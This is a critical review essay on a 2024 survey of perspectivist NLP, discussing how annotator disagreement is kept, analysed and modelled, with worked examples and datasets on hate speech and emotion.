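# The survey "Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing" by Frenda, Abercrombie, Basile and coauthors

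## What the survey set out to do and how its works were chosen

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that builds systems to classify, translate or generate human language. Many of these systems learn from examples that people have labelled by hand. For example, a research team might gather thousands of online comments, ask several annotators to mark each one as offensive or not, and train a model to reproduce their marks. The annotators rarely agree on every comment, so the team usually aggregates their labels into one per comment, mostly by majority vote, and treats that label as the correct answer, the "ground truth" or "gold standard". This is still normal practice. According to *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, AI models are usually trained on the assumption that each example has one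 right label.

Perspectivism drops this assumption. Researchers who follow it keep every annotator's label and try to model the differing views behind the labels. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the datasets and methods that this approach had produced in NLP.

An invented example shows what perspectivists object to. Five annotators, A to E, judge five comments about an ethnic minority, answering "yes" if they find a comment offensive. D and E belong to that minority.

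| Comment | A | B | C | D | E | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open slur | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | offensive |
| 2. Joke with a coded insult | no | no | no | yes | yes | not offensive |
| 3. Second joke of this kind | no | no | no | yes | yes | not offensive |
| 4. Third joke of this kind | no | no | no | yes | yes | not offensive |
| 5. Remark about a street market | no | yes | no | no | no | not offensive |

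The vote is useful on comment 5, where B probably pressed the wrong key. On comments 2, 3 and 4 it overrules D and E, who recognised an insult that the other three did not know and gave the same answer every time. Their disagreement does not appear in the last column. More comments of the same kind would not help, because D and E lose every such vote three to two. A model trained on the last column learns that coded insults are harmless, and it gets a perfect score when its makers test it against that same column.

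In real panels too, a majority label can poorly reflect the judgments of nearly everyone who took part, even where there is no recognisable minority. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) reports a study of emotion recognition in which annotators agreed with the majority less than half the time on average. In a radiological study, 13 experts diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases.

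### The survey and its terms

Three of the survey's eight authors, Simona Frenda, Valerio Basile and Alessandra Teresa Cignarella, worked at the University of Turin, and Gavin Abercrombie worked at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. The other four, Alessandro Pedrani, Raffaella Panizzon, Cristina Marco and Davide Bernardi, worked at Amazon's Alexa AI group, also in Turin. A project in partnership with Amazon Alexa funded Frenda and Basile. The British research council EPSRC supported Abercrombie, and a project financed by the foundations Compagnia di San Paolo and VolkswagenStiftung funded Cignarella. The authors declared no conflict of interest. The survey appeared in the journal *Language Resources and Evaluation*, online on 18 August 2024 and in print in June 2025.

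Frenda and colleagues present their survey as, to their knowledge, the first of perspectivist literature and datasets in NLP. This narrow claim seems fair. Cabitza and colleagues had already reviewed perspectivist work across AI, but only in one section of a paper that had other aims. *Learning from Disagreement*, by Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), is a much longer survey, but it covers a neighbouring subject, which the next part of this section discusses.

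Disaggregated labels are all the individual labels that annotators gave to a text, kept and published separately. In the example, they are the 25 entries under A to E. Frenda and colleagues distinguish weak perspectivism, in which researchers only collect and analyse these labels, from strong perspectivism, in which they also use them to train or test models.

Cabitza and colleagues use the same pair of terms slightly differently. For them, a weak perspectivist gathers many opinions but may still merge them into one label, by a weighted vote or by having someone summarise a discussion among experts. The majority column in the example could count as weakly perspectivist under their definition if the team had recruited widely, but not under the survey's, which requires the individual labels to be kept.

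Frenda and colleagues distinguish three factors that they found entangled in the literature. Disagreement is the measurable difference between annotators' observed labels, whatever its cause. Subjectivity is the extent to which a label depends on the annotator's own perception, and is one possible cause of disagreement. Reliability is a property of the annotators. Careless annotators add noise, which raises disagreement even on a task with little subjectivity. In the example, B's odd answer on comment 5 looks like carelessness, while the split on the coded jokes looks like subjectivity. The evidence is the repeated pattern under D and E, which only disaggregated labels preserve. The last column alone is not enough to tell the two causes apart.

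Three factors are probably too few. The survey's glossary also lists ambiguity and task difficulty as causes of disagreement, but the three factors cover neither. Uma and colleagues, for example, discuss how annotators who tag parts of speech disagree systematically over whether "stone" in "stone lion" is an adjective or a noun. More detailed guidelines did not settle such cases, and personal feeling and carelessness have little to do with them. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a later survey of over 120 works, instead sorts the causes into data, task and annotator factors, which gives ambiguity in the text its own place.

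### Purpose as the dividing line

Frenda and colleagues survey research that sets out to model the points of view of several people and, where possible, to interpret and explain them. They leave out work that uses disagreement only to improve a classifier, which they observe is typically tested on aggregated labels in the end. For example, a team might notice the split votes on comments 2, 3 and 4 and train its model to be less confident about similar comments. The model might then match the majority label more often on new material, but it would still give a single answer for A, B and C. As a contrast, they cite Davani and colleagues, who in 2022 predicted each annotator's labels separately and tested the predictions on individual labels.

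They also use this to distinguish their survey from that of Uma and colleagues, which covers computer vision as well as language and is partly an experiment. Uma and colleagues trained models on several datasets with the main methods for learning from disagreement to see which worked best. When a dataset had many judgements per item from good annotators, training on soft labels (the share of annotators who chose each label) worked better than training on a single label. But the ranking of methods depended heavily on how they were evaluated.

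The type of test distinguishes the two surveys less clearly than Frenda and colleagues suggest. Uma and colleagues scored their models with both "hard" measures, which count matches with one correct label, and "soft" measures, which do not assume that a single correct label exists. The surveys do differ in purpose. A model that predicted "40% offensive" for each of the three coded jokes would score perfectly on a soft test, but its predictions would not show that the same two people made up the 40% each time, which is the information that interests a perspectivist.

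A rule about purpose is harder to apply than a rule about method, and the survey applies its rule inconsistently in places. Frenda and colleagues name a 2014 paper by Plank and colleagues as an example of excluded work, yet they list the corpus from that paper among their datasets. They explain that a dataset qualified if its makers had published it with disaggregated labels, whatever their purpose. That explanation does not cover a 2019 method by Liu and colleagues, which the survey includes even though it describes the work as modelling the spread of labels without intending to model perspectives.

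Frenda and colleagues also classify perspectivist annotation as descriptive, using a distinction that Röttger and colleagues drew in 2022. In prescriptive annotation, annotators are trained to apply one fixed policy and discouraged from being subjective. In descriptive annotation, they are invited to judge for themselves. Röttger and colleagues did not rank either approach above the other, and a platform that wants its written rules applied consistently may have good reason to choose prescriptive annotation.

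### From an online call to 37 papers

The search began with the Perspectivist Data Manifesto, a web page. The survey's reference list dates it to 2021 and names 25 authors, four of whom also co-wrote the survey. A University of Bologna seminar notice, *Modeling and Evaluation for Perspectivist NLP*, describes Basile as the Manifesto's main proponent. In the abstract of his APPIA talk *The perspectivist approach to natural language processing* (2022), Basile described the Manifesto as an effort to preserve disagreement in data-centred AI, and strong perspectivism as the extension of that principle to the whole NLP pipeline.

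The Manifesto asks readers to stop publishing datasets with only aggregated labels, to promote perspectivist methods among colleagues and in the footnotes of their papers, and to send in links to relevant literature and to datasets with disaggregated labels. Frenda and colleagues received replies over about six months in 2022, mainly by e-mail and on Twitter. Some people sent their own work, and others pointed to work by other groups.

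Two other sources supplemented the call. One was the Learning with Disagreements competition, in which organisers release datasets with several labels per item and teams submit systems that learn from them. *SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) presents the first edition, a common testing framework with five datasets for tasks ranging from part-of-speech tagging to image classification. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) documents the second edition, which used four datasets of abusive and offensive language. The other source was the first workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP (NLPerspectives), held in Marseille on the afternoon of 20 June 2022, which supplied 15 papers.

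All this yielded 40 publications. Eleven scholars reviewed them, the eight authors among them. For each dataset they recorded the phenomenon, language and domain, what its makers had disclosed about the annotators, and why the makers had chosen not to aggregate. They then assessed every paper on four criteria:

- whether its annotation task was objective, like part-of-speech tagging, or subjective, like judging whether a tweet is offensive;
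- the role of perspectivism in the work;
- its novelty, from uncharted territory down to a replication with small variations;
- its advantages over a non-perspectivist approach, and its limits.

To keep the eleven reviewers consistent, the authors drafted model answers. The answers on the role of perspectivism form a scale with three grades. In the top grade, perspectivism is central to the work, whose main purpose is to bring out several perspectives in the data or to build models that are perspective-aware, fair or transparent. In the middle grade, the researchers take perspectivism into account but also pursue another purpose. In the bottom grade, a reader can infer perspectivism from the work, but it is not among the main purposes.

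After this assessment, 37 of the 40 publications remained. Frenda and colleagues explain that some works turned out to have no real methodological connection with perspectivism, but they do not name the three they dropped or give a cut-off on the scale. The criteria seem to have served more to describe the collection than to filter it, since the authors say they kept the model answers general "to encompass all the selected papers".

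### How far the sample can be trusted

In a standard systematic review, researchers search chosen databases for a fixed set of keywords and report every step so that others can repeat the search. Frenda and colleagues say they followed this procedure only in part. They argue that keyword searches depend on a shared vocabulary, which perspectivist NLP did not yet have. One aim of the survey was to supply it.

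This argument has some merit. Several of the works the survey covers never mention perspectivism and use terms such as personalisation, human-centred methods or annotator bias. Others come from research on privacy or computer vision, so a keyword search of the NLP literature would probably have missed them. Asking colleagues can turn up such work. But the argument only explains why one search term would fail. It doesn't rule out searching for a dozen terms or following the citations of papers already found. The survey's glossary would have supplied a first list of terms.

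The vocabulary also cannot explain some of the gaps. The survey omits Jury Learning, a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues that predicts how individual annotators would vote and lets the user choose the make-up of the jury, although it is close to a textbook case of strong perspectivism. Cabitza and colleagues, with Basile as a co-author, had listed Gordon and colleagues' 2022 work among perspectivist approaches the year before the survey. Xu and Jurgens discuss Jury Learning and two other works that the survey lacks: a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues of how annotators' beliefs affect toxicity labels, and a 2023 model by Fleisig and colleagues for cases where the majority is wrong.

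The survey's authors had a network rather than a search, and they were near its centre. Abercrombie and Basile belonged to the five-person team that organised the workshop and edited its proceedings, NLPerspectives' *1st Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (2022). Under NLPerspectives' *Call for Papers* (2022), at least three reviewers read each submission without knowing its authors, and the organisers made the final decision. Abercrombie and Basile also co-wrote the paper on the 2023 competition. The channels were connected too, since the call for papers linked to the Manifesto's website and, according to one workshop paper on a corpus of political debate, the Manifesto would list that paper's data.

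The workshop, held in a single afternoon, supplied 15 of the 40 candidates. Three candidates were rejected, so at least 12 of the 37 works in the final sample, about a third, came from the workshop. At least four of the works covered are by the survey's own authors, including the only one on explaining models. That is hard to avoid when the founders of a small field write its first survey, and nothing suggests that they favoured their own papers. However, Frenda and colleagues mention no rule that kept reviewers from assessing their own work. They also don't publish the eleven reviewers' individual grades or report how often the reviewers disagreed, which is odd because they urge other researchers to publish disaggregated labels.

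The way the works were chosen limits what a reader can infer from the survey's counts, though it matters little for the survey's use as a catalogue of what researchers have tried. Frenda and coauthors observe that almost all the works are from 2020 or later and take this as one sign of a young community. But a search through an online call, a 2022 workshop and competitions from 2021 and 2023 would have found mostly recent work anyway. Xu and Jurgens trace the modelling of individual annotators back to a 2013 paper by Cohn and Specia on translation quality. The large share of datasets on hate speech and abuse may also reflect how the works were chosen, since all four datasets of the 2023 competition were on that subject.

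The replies to the call came in during 2022 and the second competition paper appeared in April 2023, so the search also largely predates research on whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can imitate particular groups of annotators. In their own survey, Xu and Jurgens found about a dozen papers on that question, though they too kept most of them for a discussion of future work. By November 2025 the competition had moved to the workshop, and the proceedings, *The 4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (NLPerspectives, 2025), included entries that gave a language model an annotator's earlier labels and had it predict the next ones.

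## Collecting and publishing each annotator's labels

Before annotation starts, dataset creators have to decide whether they want annotators' own judgements (descriptive annotation) or the consistent use of one rule (prescriptive annotation). Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that descriptive labels suit the study of differing beliefs, while prescriptive labels suit a model that has to apply a set policy.

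A prescriptive team has to write rules for the hard cases, and the rules can grow very long. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in March 2021 ran to 300 pages. A descriptive team is in effect running an opinion survey, so it has to say whose opinions it wants, and it would need dozens or even hundreds of annotators for every text to represent them properly. Few teams manage that. Röttger and colleagues mention one that collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

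They also tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group also judged posts against the criteria, but with only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 with detailed guidelines, 0.20 with the personal question and 0.15 with the short definition.

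The short definition apparently did nothing to bring the control group into agreement, since its members disagreed about much the same posts as the people answering from personal feeling. A team that supplies only a definition may therefore collect personal judgements while believing it has set a standard. Röttger and colleagues think that most NLP datasets don't specify whether annotators should give their own views or apply a shared standard, and so neither record an interpretable range of views nor apply one view consistently.

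Frenda and colleagues class perspectivist annotation as descriptive, but some datasets in their survey fit that description less well. The annotators of Brexit-HS, described below, were all briefed and trained so that they would understand the categories alike, and the annotators of ArMIS followed existing guidelines on misogyny. If people still differ along group lines after the same training, loose instructions are a less likely explanation, so the poorer fit is not necessarily a weakness.

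### What to publish, and what builders do publish

The survey draws on two earlier lists of recommendations. Prabhakaran and coauthors asked in 2021 for each annotator's labels, sociodemographic information about the annotators, and an account of how the team recruited and selected them and assigned them texts. Basile and coauthors, in the same year, also wanted annotators to state their confidence in each answer, which helps to find the most difficult cases. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) also mentions annotator identifiers and the time each annotation took.

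The invented example of the five annotators shows why each item is useful. Without identifiers, nobody could tell that the same two people, D and E, objected to all three coded jokes. Annotator metadata shows that both belong to the minority in question, and the recruitment details show whether the team sought out members of that minority or included them by chance. If B spent half a second on the remark about the street market and reported low confidence, B's label is much more likely to be a slip.

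Annotators of prescriptive datasets rarely record which guideline they relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a method that reports the guidelines along with the label for every text. Readers could then see whether two annotators applied different rules or interpreted the same rule differently.

The survey's table of datasets shows that practice lags far behind the recommendations. It lists 21 datasets, 11 of them on hate speech or other undesirable language. It gives information about the annotators for only seven, and for five of those it gives only one kind, such as gender for a collection of Danish book reviews. Only two of the ten datasets on other subjects have any such information, which leaves almost no data for studying whether annotators' backgrounds affect how they judge arguments, for example. Most of the datasets include English, and the four that don't are in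 Arabic, Danish, Italian and Slovenian.

Three of the 21 datasets are for image tasks, which is odd in a survey of language processing. Two of them, on outdoor scenes and on the subjects of pictures, entered the survey through the 2021 competition, and the third concerns questions about images. Of the other 18 datasets, 11 concern undesirable language. Frenda and colleagues mark 14 of the 21 datasets as open and six as available on request. They mark the Danish reviews as unavailable, although they chose datasets whose makers had published the individual labels.

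Anyone who reuses the table should check it against the original papers. The survey's text describes the Slovenian hate speech data as YouTube comments, while the table lists tweets. The column for the number of annotators mixes totals with counts per item. Its "15" for the Jigsaw rater pools is the number of ratings per comment, and its "10" for the questions about images matches the number of answers per question. The text also describes Brexit-HS as having irony labels, which its makers do not report.

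### Four datasets with information about their annotators

| Dataset | Texts | Annotators | Labels per text | Recorded about annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit-HS | 1,120 English tweets | 6 | 6 | target or control group |
| ArMIS | 943 Arabic tweets | 3 | 3 | gender, political view |
| Jigsaw rater pools | 25,500 English news comments | hundreds | 15 | ethnicity or LGBTQ identity, by pool |
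| ToxCR | 107,620 English comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan | 17,280 | 5 | demographics, beliefs, experience of harassment |

Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021), in *Whose Opinions Matter?*, built the Brexit-HS dataset so that people targeted by hate speech could help label it. They filtered about five million #Brexit tweets from June 2016 using keywords on immigration, Islam and xenophobia, then drew 1,120 at random. The target group was three volunteers of Muslim background, who were immigrants or students from developing countries, and the control group was three researchers with a western background. All six labelled every tweet for hate speech, aggressiveness, offensiveness and stereotype.

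On hate speech, kappa was 0.52 to 0.66 for pairs of annotators within the target group, 0.41 to 0.45 for pairs within the control group, and 0.20 to 0.28 for pairs with one annotator from each group. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* notes that whenever the two groups split completely, the target group saw hate and the control group did not. On stereotypes, however, one control annotator agreed more with each of the three Muslim annotators than with either of the other controls. The control group also had experience in linguistic annotation, so the differences between the groups may not be due only to religion and origin.

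ArMIS is smaller still. Its three annotators described themselves as a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman, and all three agreed on 65% of the tweets. In *ArMIS*, Almanea and Poesio (2022) call it, to their knowledge, the first dataset for studying in detail how beliefs affect labels for misogyny and sexism. Frenda and colleagues attribute the disagreements to differing degrees of religious belief, whereas the 2023 competition released the annotators' gender and political view. The data cannot show which of these traits explains the disagreements, because there is only one annotator for each position. The only man is also the only conservative, and any of the three may have idiosyncratic labelling habits.

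Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) reduced this problem in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* by working on a large scale. Through an outside company, they recruited three pools of American annotators: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who identified as neither. Of the 25,500 comments, a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. Five annotators from each pool rated every comment, which produced 382,500 annotations.

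The differences between the pools were mostly small but statistically significant, as even tiny differences are with this many annotations. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and not significantly different from the African American pool's. The gap was widest for threats, where the control pool's odds were 18% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and 29% lower than the African American pool's.

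Pools can differ more on single comments than they do on average. For about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. One commenter remarked that a news story had left out that the killer was black and the victims white. All the African American annotators found this toxic and none of the controls did. Goyal and colleagues found that 71% of the high-disagreement comments mentioned an identity group, compared with 49% of the comments that the pools rated the same on average. This suggests that annotators' identity matters, but averages of five ratings vary by chance, and comments about identity may divide any two panels. A second control pool would have shown how often two groups of similar people differ by a full point.

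Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, instead recruited widely and asked participants about themselves afterwards. The 17,280 participants, all US-based workers on the crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk, rated comments in batches of 20. The odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for people to whom it was not, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not. Gender made no significant difference.

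Participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. This figure does not represent ordinary online talk, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately picked more comments from the range in which a pilot had shown the most disagreement. They collected five ratings per comment because another pilot had shown that the average of five was usually within 10% of the average of ten. Five ratings are reasonable for estimating an average but can easily miss the views of minorities. About 16% of the participants identified as LGBTQ+, so if annotators were assigned at random, about four in ten comments would have no LGBTQ+ annotator.

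The survey reports that Kumar and colleagues, who made ToxCR, improved the accuracy of existing toxicity classifiers by 86% on average by taking individual differences into account. This is a relative gain, from 0.37 to 0.68. Both figures come from Perspective API, a Google tool that scores how likely a comment is to seem toxic. Without retraining the tool, they compared one cut-off score shared by everyone with a separate cut-off for each participant, and checked both against the comments each person had not wanted to see.

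The baseline is very weak because the shared cut-off was so low that it flagged most comments, and 65% of its flags were wrong. The published figures imply that a filter that removed nothing would have scored around 0.6. The personal cut-offs also had an advantage, since the researchers chose each one to fit the person's own ratings and do not describe testing it on held-out ratings. For 21.6% of participants, the best cut-off was zero, which means flagging everything. Cut-offs for demographic groups helped much less. The largest gain was 20.6%, for age groups, and there was no gain for LGBTQ+ status.

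### Telling a different view from a mistake

A dataset that keeps every label also keeps the annotators' mistakes. Haralabopoulos and coauthors proposed in 2020 to mix objective test items into a subjective task and to judge annotators only on those items. In the invented example, the open slur could be a test item. An annotator who called it harmless would look unreliable, while D and E's answers on the coded jokes would not count against them.

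Frenda and colleagues compare this to majority voting, because both filter out people with unusual answers. The comparison seems a little harsh, since the method leaves the disputed items alone, but much depends on who decides which items are objective. Goyal and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they screened applicants with 50 questions and required 75% correct answers. They left ambiguous examples about the two identity groups out of the screening to avoid imposing an answer on the matter they were studying.

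Test items are better at identifying annotators who are often careless than at catching occasional slips. B would pass the test item with the slur and still press the wrong key on the text about the street market. Repeated labelling addresses this by having the same person label the same text again later, without seeing the earlier answer. Abercrombie and coauthors report in *Consistency is Key* (2025) that annotators were inconsistent with themselves about 25% of the time. Two people with identical views who were this inconsistent would also disagree with each other on about a quarter of the texts, so only disagreement beyond that level needs a difference of view to explain it. A changed answer may also come from an ambiguous text or second thoughts rather than an error.

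Researchers can also examine the disagreements themselves, as Hautli-Janisz and coauthors did in 2022 for a corpus of arguments in dialogue. They separated annotation errors, in which someone had misapplied the guidelines, from fuzziness and ambiguity. This takes expert time and works only where the experts can tell why the annotators disagreed.

Akhtar and colleagues offer a calculation for cases where groups are involved. Their polarisation index is high when each group agrees internally but the groups disagree with each other. For yes/no labels, their agreement score *a* works out as the square of the difference between the share of "yes" and the share of "no". The index for one text is then

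*P* = (average of *a* within each group) × (1 − *a* for all annotators together).

For the coded jokes, A, B and C agree fully, as do D and E, so the average agreement within the groups is 1. All five together split three to two, which gives *a* = 0.04 and *P* = 0.96. For the remark about the street market, B disagrees with A and C by answering "yes", which lowers the agreement within their group, and *P* falls to 0.36. In Brexit-HS, the average for hate speech was 0.14 with the real groups, and no other division of the six annotators exceeded 0.09. The real groups also had the highest average for aggressiveness and offensiveness, but not for stereotype. Six people can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so ranking first in one category would be weak evidence by itself.

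Two papers from 2026 suggest that annotators differ in stable ways even without such groups. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits the variation in labels into parts due to the item, the annotator and the relation between annotators. In its case study, lasting individual tendencies and consistent alliances between annotators contributed to the disagreement, along with ambiguous items. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label. One chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often, which looks more like habit than random error.

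In 2022, Biester and coauthors compared men's and women's labels in four datasets, on emotion, sentiment, word similarity and inference between sentences, and mostly found no significant differences. Researchers usually treat some of these tasks as objective. This result and the one on gender in ToxCR give reason not to assume that any recorded trait will explain disagreement on any task.

### Working conditions and whose views count

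Mathieu Valette's *What Does Perspectivism Mean?* (2024) criticises the approach on methodological and ethical grounds, and examines annotation as managed labour. The two concerns overlap, because a label that someone chose quickly, for little money and from a short list of options is weak evidence of a point of view, however carefully researchers preserve it. Kumar and colleagues paid one dollar for a task that took a median of 13 minutes, or about $4.60 an hour, below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The Muslim annotators of Brexit-HS were volunteers, and they read tweets that the researchers had selected as likely to contain abuse of immigrants and Muslims.

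A perspectivist can reply that aggregated datasets depend on the same kind of labour, and that better conditions are compatible with the approach. Goyal and colleagues obtained an assurance that annotators would earn at least the local minimum wage, used Perspective API to limit the share of probably toxic comments to 30%, and offered a chatroom for support. These measures answer part of the objection, but pay is not in either list of recommendations, as the survey summarises them, and the survey's table has no column for it. The remedies for poor method can also add to annotators' burden, because they involve collecting confidence ratings, repeated labels and personal details.

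In 2022, Fortuna and coauthors raised the separate problem of whose views a dataset should include. A team that keeps every label also keeps those of annotators who share the prejudice in a hateful comment, and valuing differing views does not by itself determine how much weight those labels deserve. Brexit-HS and the Jigsaw pools in effect address this by drawing annotators from the targeted groups. Goyal and colleagues recommend such pools for comments that mention identity groups, but concede that members of a group can be biased against it and that nobody yet knows what to do when pools disagree.

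Perspectivists can add that a majority vote also decides whose views count, though less openly. When labels are kept separate and published with metadata, a later user can decide differently, for instance by using only D's and E's labels for the coded jokes, if the original team recruited people like them.

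## Training models on individual labels

A team that keeps every label has to decide what its model should predict. Frenda and colleagues sort the modelling papers in their survey into five categories, each of which implies a different prediction target and different data requirements. The table applies these categories to the invented example, with one more coded joke that nobody has labelled yet.

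| Category | Prediction for the new joke | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Label distribution | 40% "offensive" | several labels per text, with or without names |
| Disagreement | "no" for A, B and C, "yes" for D and E | annotator identifiers, and texts that several annotators share |
| Individual perspectives | "yes" for D | identifiers and D's earlier labels |
| Human beliefs | "yes" for D, from D's position among all annotators | identifiers and enough labels to place each person |
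| Human bias | "yes" for D, from D's usual distance from the average | D's earlier labels, and other people's labels for the same texts |

None of these targets requires annotator metadata, which is fortunate because so few datasets include any.

Only one paper in the survey, by Liu and colleagues in 2019, predicts label distributions. It groups texts with similar meanings and pools their labels, so each text needs fewer labels of its own. The three coded jokes would form one sample of 15 labels. Six of these are "yes", which gives the 40% in the table.

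The papers in the other categories date from 2020 to 2022. The two on disagreement used BERT, a small language model from 2018, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The comparisons between methods that share the same base model are still informative.

### Dividing annotators into two groups

Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, looked for groups of like-minded annotators using only their labels. Their method has four steps:

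1. List every way of dividing the annotators into two groups.
2. For each division, compute the polarisation index of every text, as for Brexit-HS, and take the average.
3. Keep the division with the highest average and take a majority vote within each group, which gives two sets of labels for the same texts.
4. Train one classifier on each set.

Five annotators can be split into two groups in 15 ways. In the invented example, separating D and E from the others gives the highest average, 0.65, and the next best split gives 0.44. D and E's group labels the slur and all three jokes offensive, while the other group labels only the slur offensive. A and C still outvote B on the remark about the street market, so the method preserves the minority view and discards B's slip.

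Akhtar and colleagues tested the method on English tweets labelled for sexism and racism and on Italian tweets labelled for homophobia. They also built an "inclusive" classifier, which flags a tweet if either group's classifier flags it. The scores below are F1 scores for the hateful tweets, which combine precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful tweets that the classifier flags).

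| Dataset | Hateful tweets | Overall majority | Group 1 | Group 2 | Inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 810 of 6,361 | 75.6 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 77.8 |
| Racism | 100 of 6,361 | 31.2 | 48.8 | 41.9 | 54.2 |
| Homophobia | 224 of 1,859 | 27.3 | 35.5 | 26.2 | 36.7 |

The inclusive classifier beat the classifier trained on overall majority labels every time, mainly because it flagged more tweets. On racism, its recall was 61%, compared with 19% for the majority classifier, but its precision was 53%, compared with 85%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that its design favours the label "hateful". They did not check whether the majority classifier would have done as well with a lower threshold for flagging. The racism test set also contained only about 20 racist tweets.

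It is also doubtful that the search found real groups. For sexism, kappa was 0.58 among all annotators and 0.53 and 0.64 within the two groups. For racism, it was 0.23 overall and 0.22 and 0.25 within the groups. Akhtar and colleagues assume that the groups reflect culture or social background, but they don't report comparing the groups with what was known about the annotators, even though the English data came from both activists and crowd workers. They also tested all the classifiers on one fixed set of labels per dataset, so a classifier that had learned D and E's view perfectly would be marked wrong on every coded joke.

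The exhaustive search is practical only for small teams, because each additional annotator roughly doubles the number of divisions. Twenty annotators already allow 524,287.

### One output per annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) models each annotator individually rather than in groups. In its "multi-task" model, BERT turns each post into a list of 768 numbers, which is the same for every annotator. Each annotator has a separate output layer that converts those numbers into the probability that this person would call the post hateful. During training, the model's error on a post counts only the annotators who labelled it, and this error adjusts both their output layers and BERT. Because everyone's labels help train BERT, each annotator's predictions benefit from posts that the annotator never saw. For a new post, every output layer makes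 a prediction, and a user can keep the separate predictions or take a majority vote.

The main test used the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. It had 18 annotators, usually three per post.

| Model | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trained on majority labels | 57.3 | not reported | 20.5 |
| Ensemble of 18 separate models | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
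| Multi-label: one layer with 18 outputs | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task: one layer per annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The multi-task model predicted the majority label slightly better than the baseline, a model trained on that label, and needed almost no extra computation. The ensemble did worst on majority labels, probably because some of its 18 models were trained on few posts. For yes/no labels, the multi-label and multi-task designs can represent exactly the same predictions, so the 2.6-point difference between them probably comes from details of training. The multi-task model's lead over the baseline is only 2.2 points, so it is weak evidence that the multi-task design is better.

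Results were weaker on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit posts with 82 annotators. The multi-task model beat the baseline on only two of six emotions. Twenty-nine annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, and some had never marked a particular emotion, which left their output layers with no positive example. Without these 29 people, the model beat the baseline on four emotions, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

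Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues see another advantage in the spread of the 18 predictions, which matched real disagreement on Gab posts better than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty. A moderation team could use this spread to send disputed posts to a person. However, a model trained only to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well, so this benefit does not depend on modelling individuals.

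For larger pools, they suggested one output per cluster of annotators. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), a study of 40 datasets, mostly in African languages. They computed kappa for each pair of annotators on the texts both had labelled, clustered annotators with high agreement, and took a majority vote within each cluster. Clustering made a difference only where a dataset had more annotators than labels per text. They report 15 such cases, and in 11 of them multi-task models did better with one output per cluster than with one per annotator.

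Belay and colleagues' comparison with majority voting is less convincing. For sentiment in Mozambican Portuguese, the majority baseline scored 26.5, which is what a model would get by answering "neutral" every time. At least two other baselines also scored about as low as a constant answer would, so these models had apparently learned very little. They also scored the final predictions against majority labels, so the results don't show how well the models predicted the smaller clusters.

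### Personal Emotional Bias

Miłkowski, Gruza and colleagues (2021), in *Personal Bias in Prediction of Emotions Elicited by Textual Opinions*, described individuals with far fewer numbers. Their Personal Emotional Bias (PEB) measures how a person's ratings of one emotion usually differ from other people's. For person *u* and emotion *c*,

PEB(*u*, *c*) = average of (*v* − *μ*) / *σ* over the texts that *u* has already rated,

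where *v* is the person's rating of a text, *μ* is other people's average rating of it, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the ratings.

Suppose a reader rates the joy in three reviews as 4, 3 and 1. Other readers' ratings average 2, 2.5 and 1, with standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 1. The reader's ratings are therefore 2, 1 and 0 standard deviations above the average, and the mean of these, 1, is the reader's PEB for joy. A model given this number with a new review can raise its prediction for this reader. Frenda and colleagues report that adding PEB improved predictions of individuals' emotions.

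PEB takes little computation, but it averages over all texts, so opposite tendencies cancel out. A reader who finds far more joy than others in reviews of dog hotels and far less in reviews of nurseries could have a PEB of zero. A similar measure for D would show that D calls more comments offensive than most people do, but not that the difference comes entirely from coded jokes.

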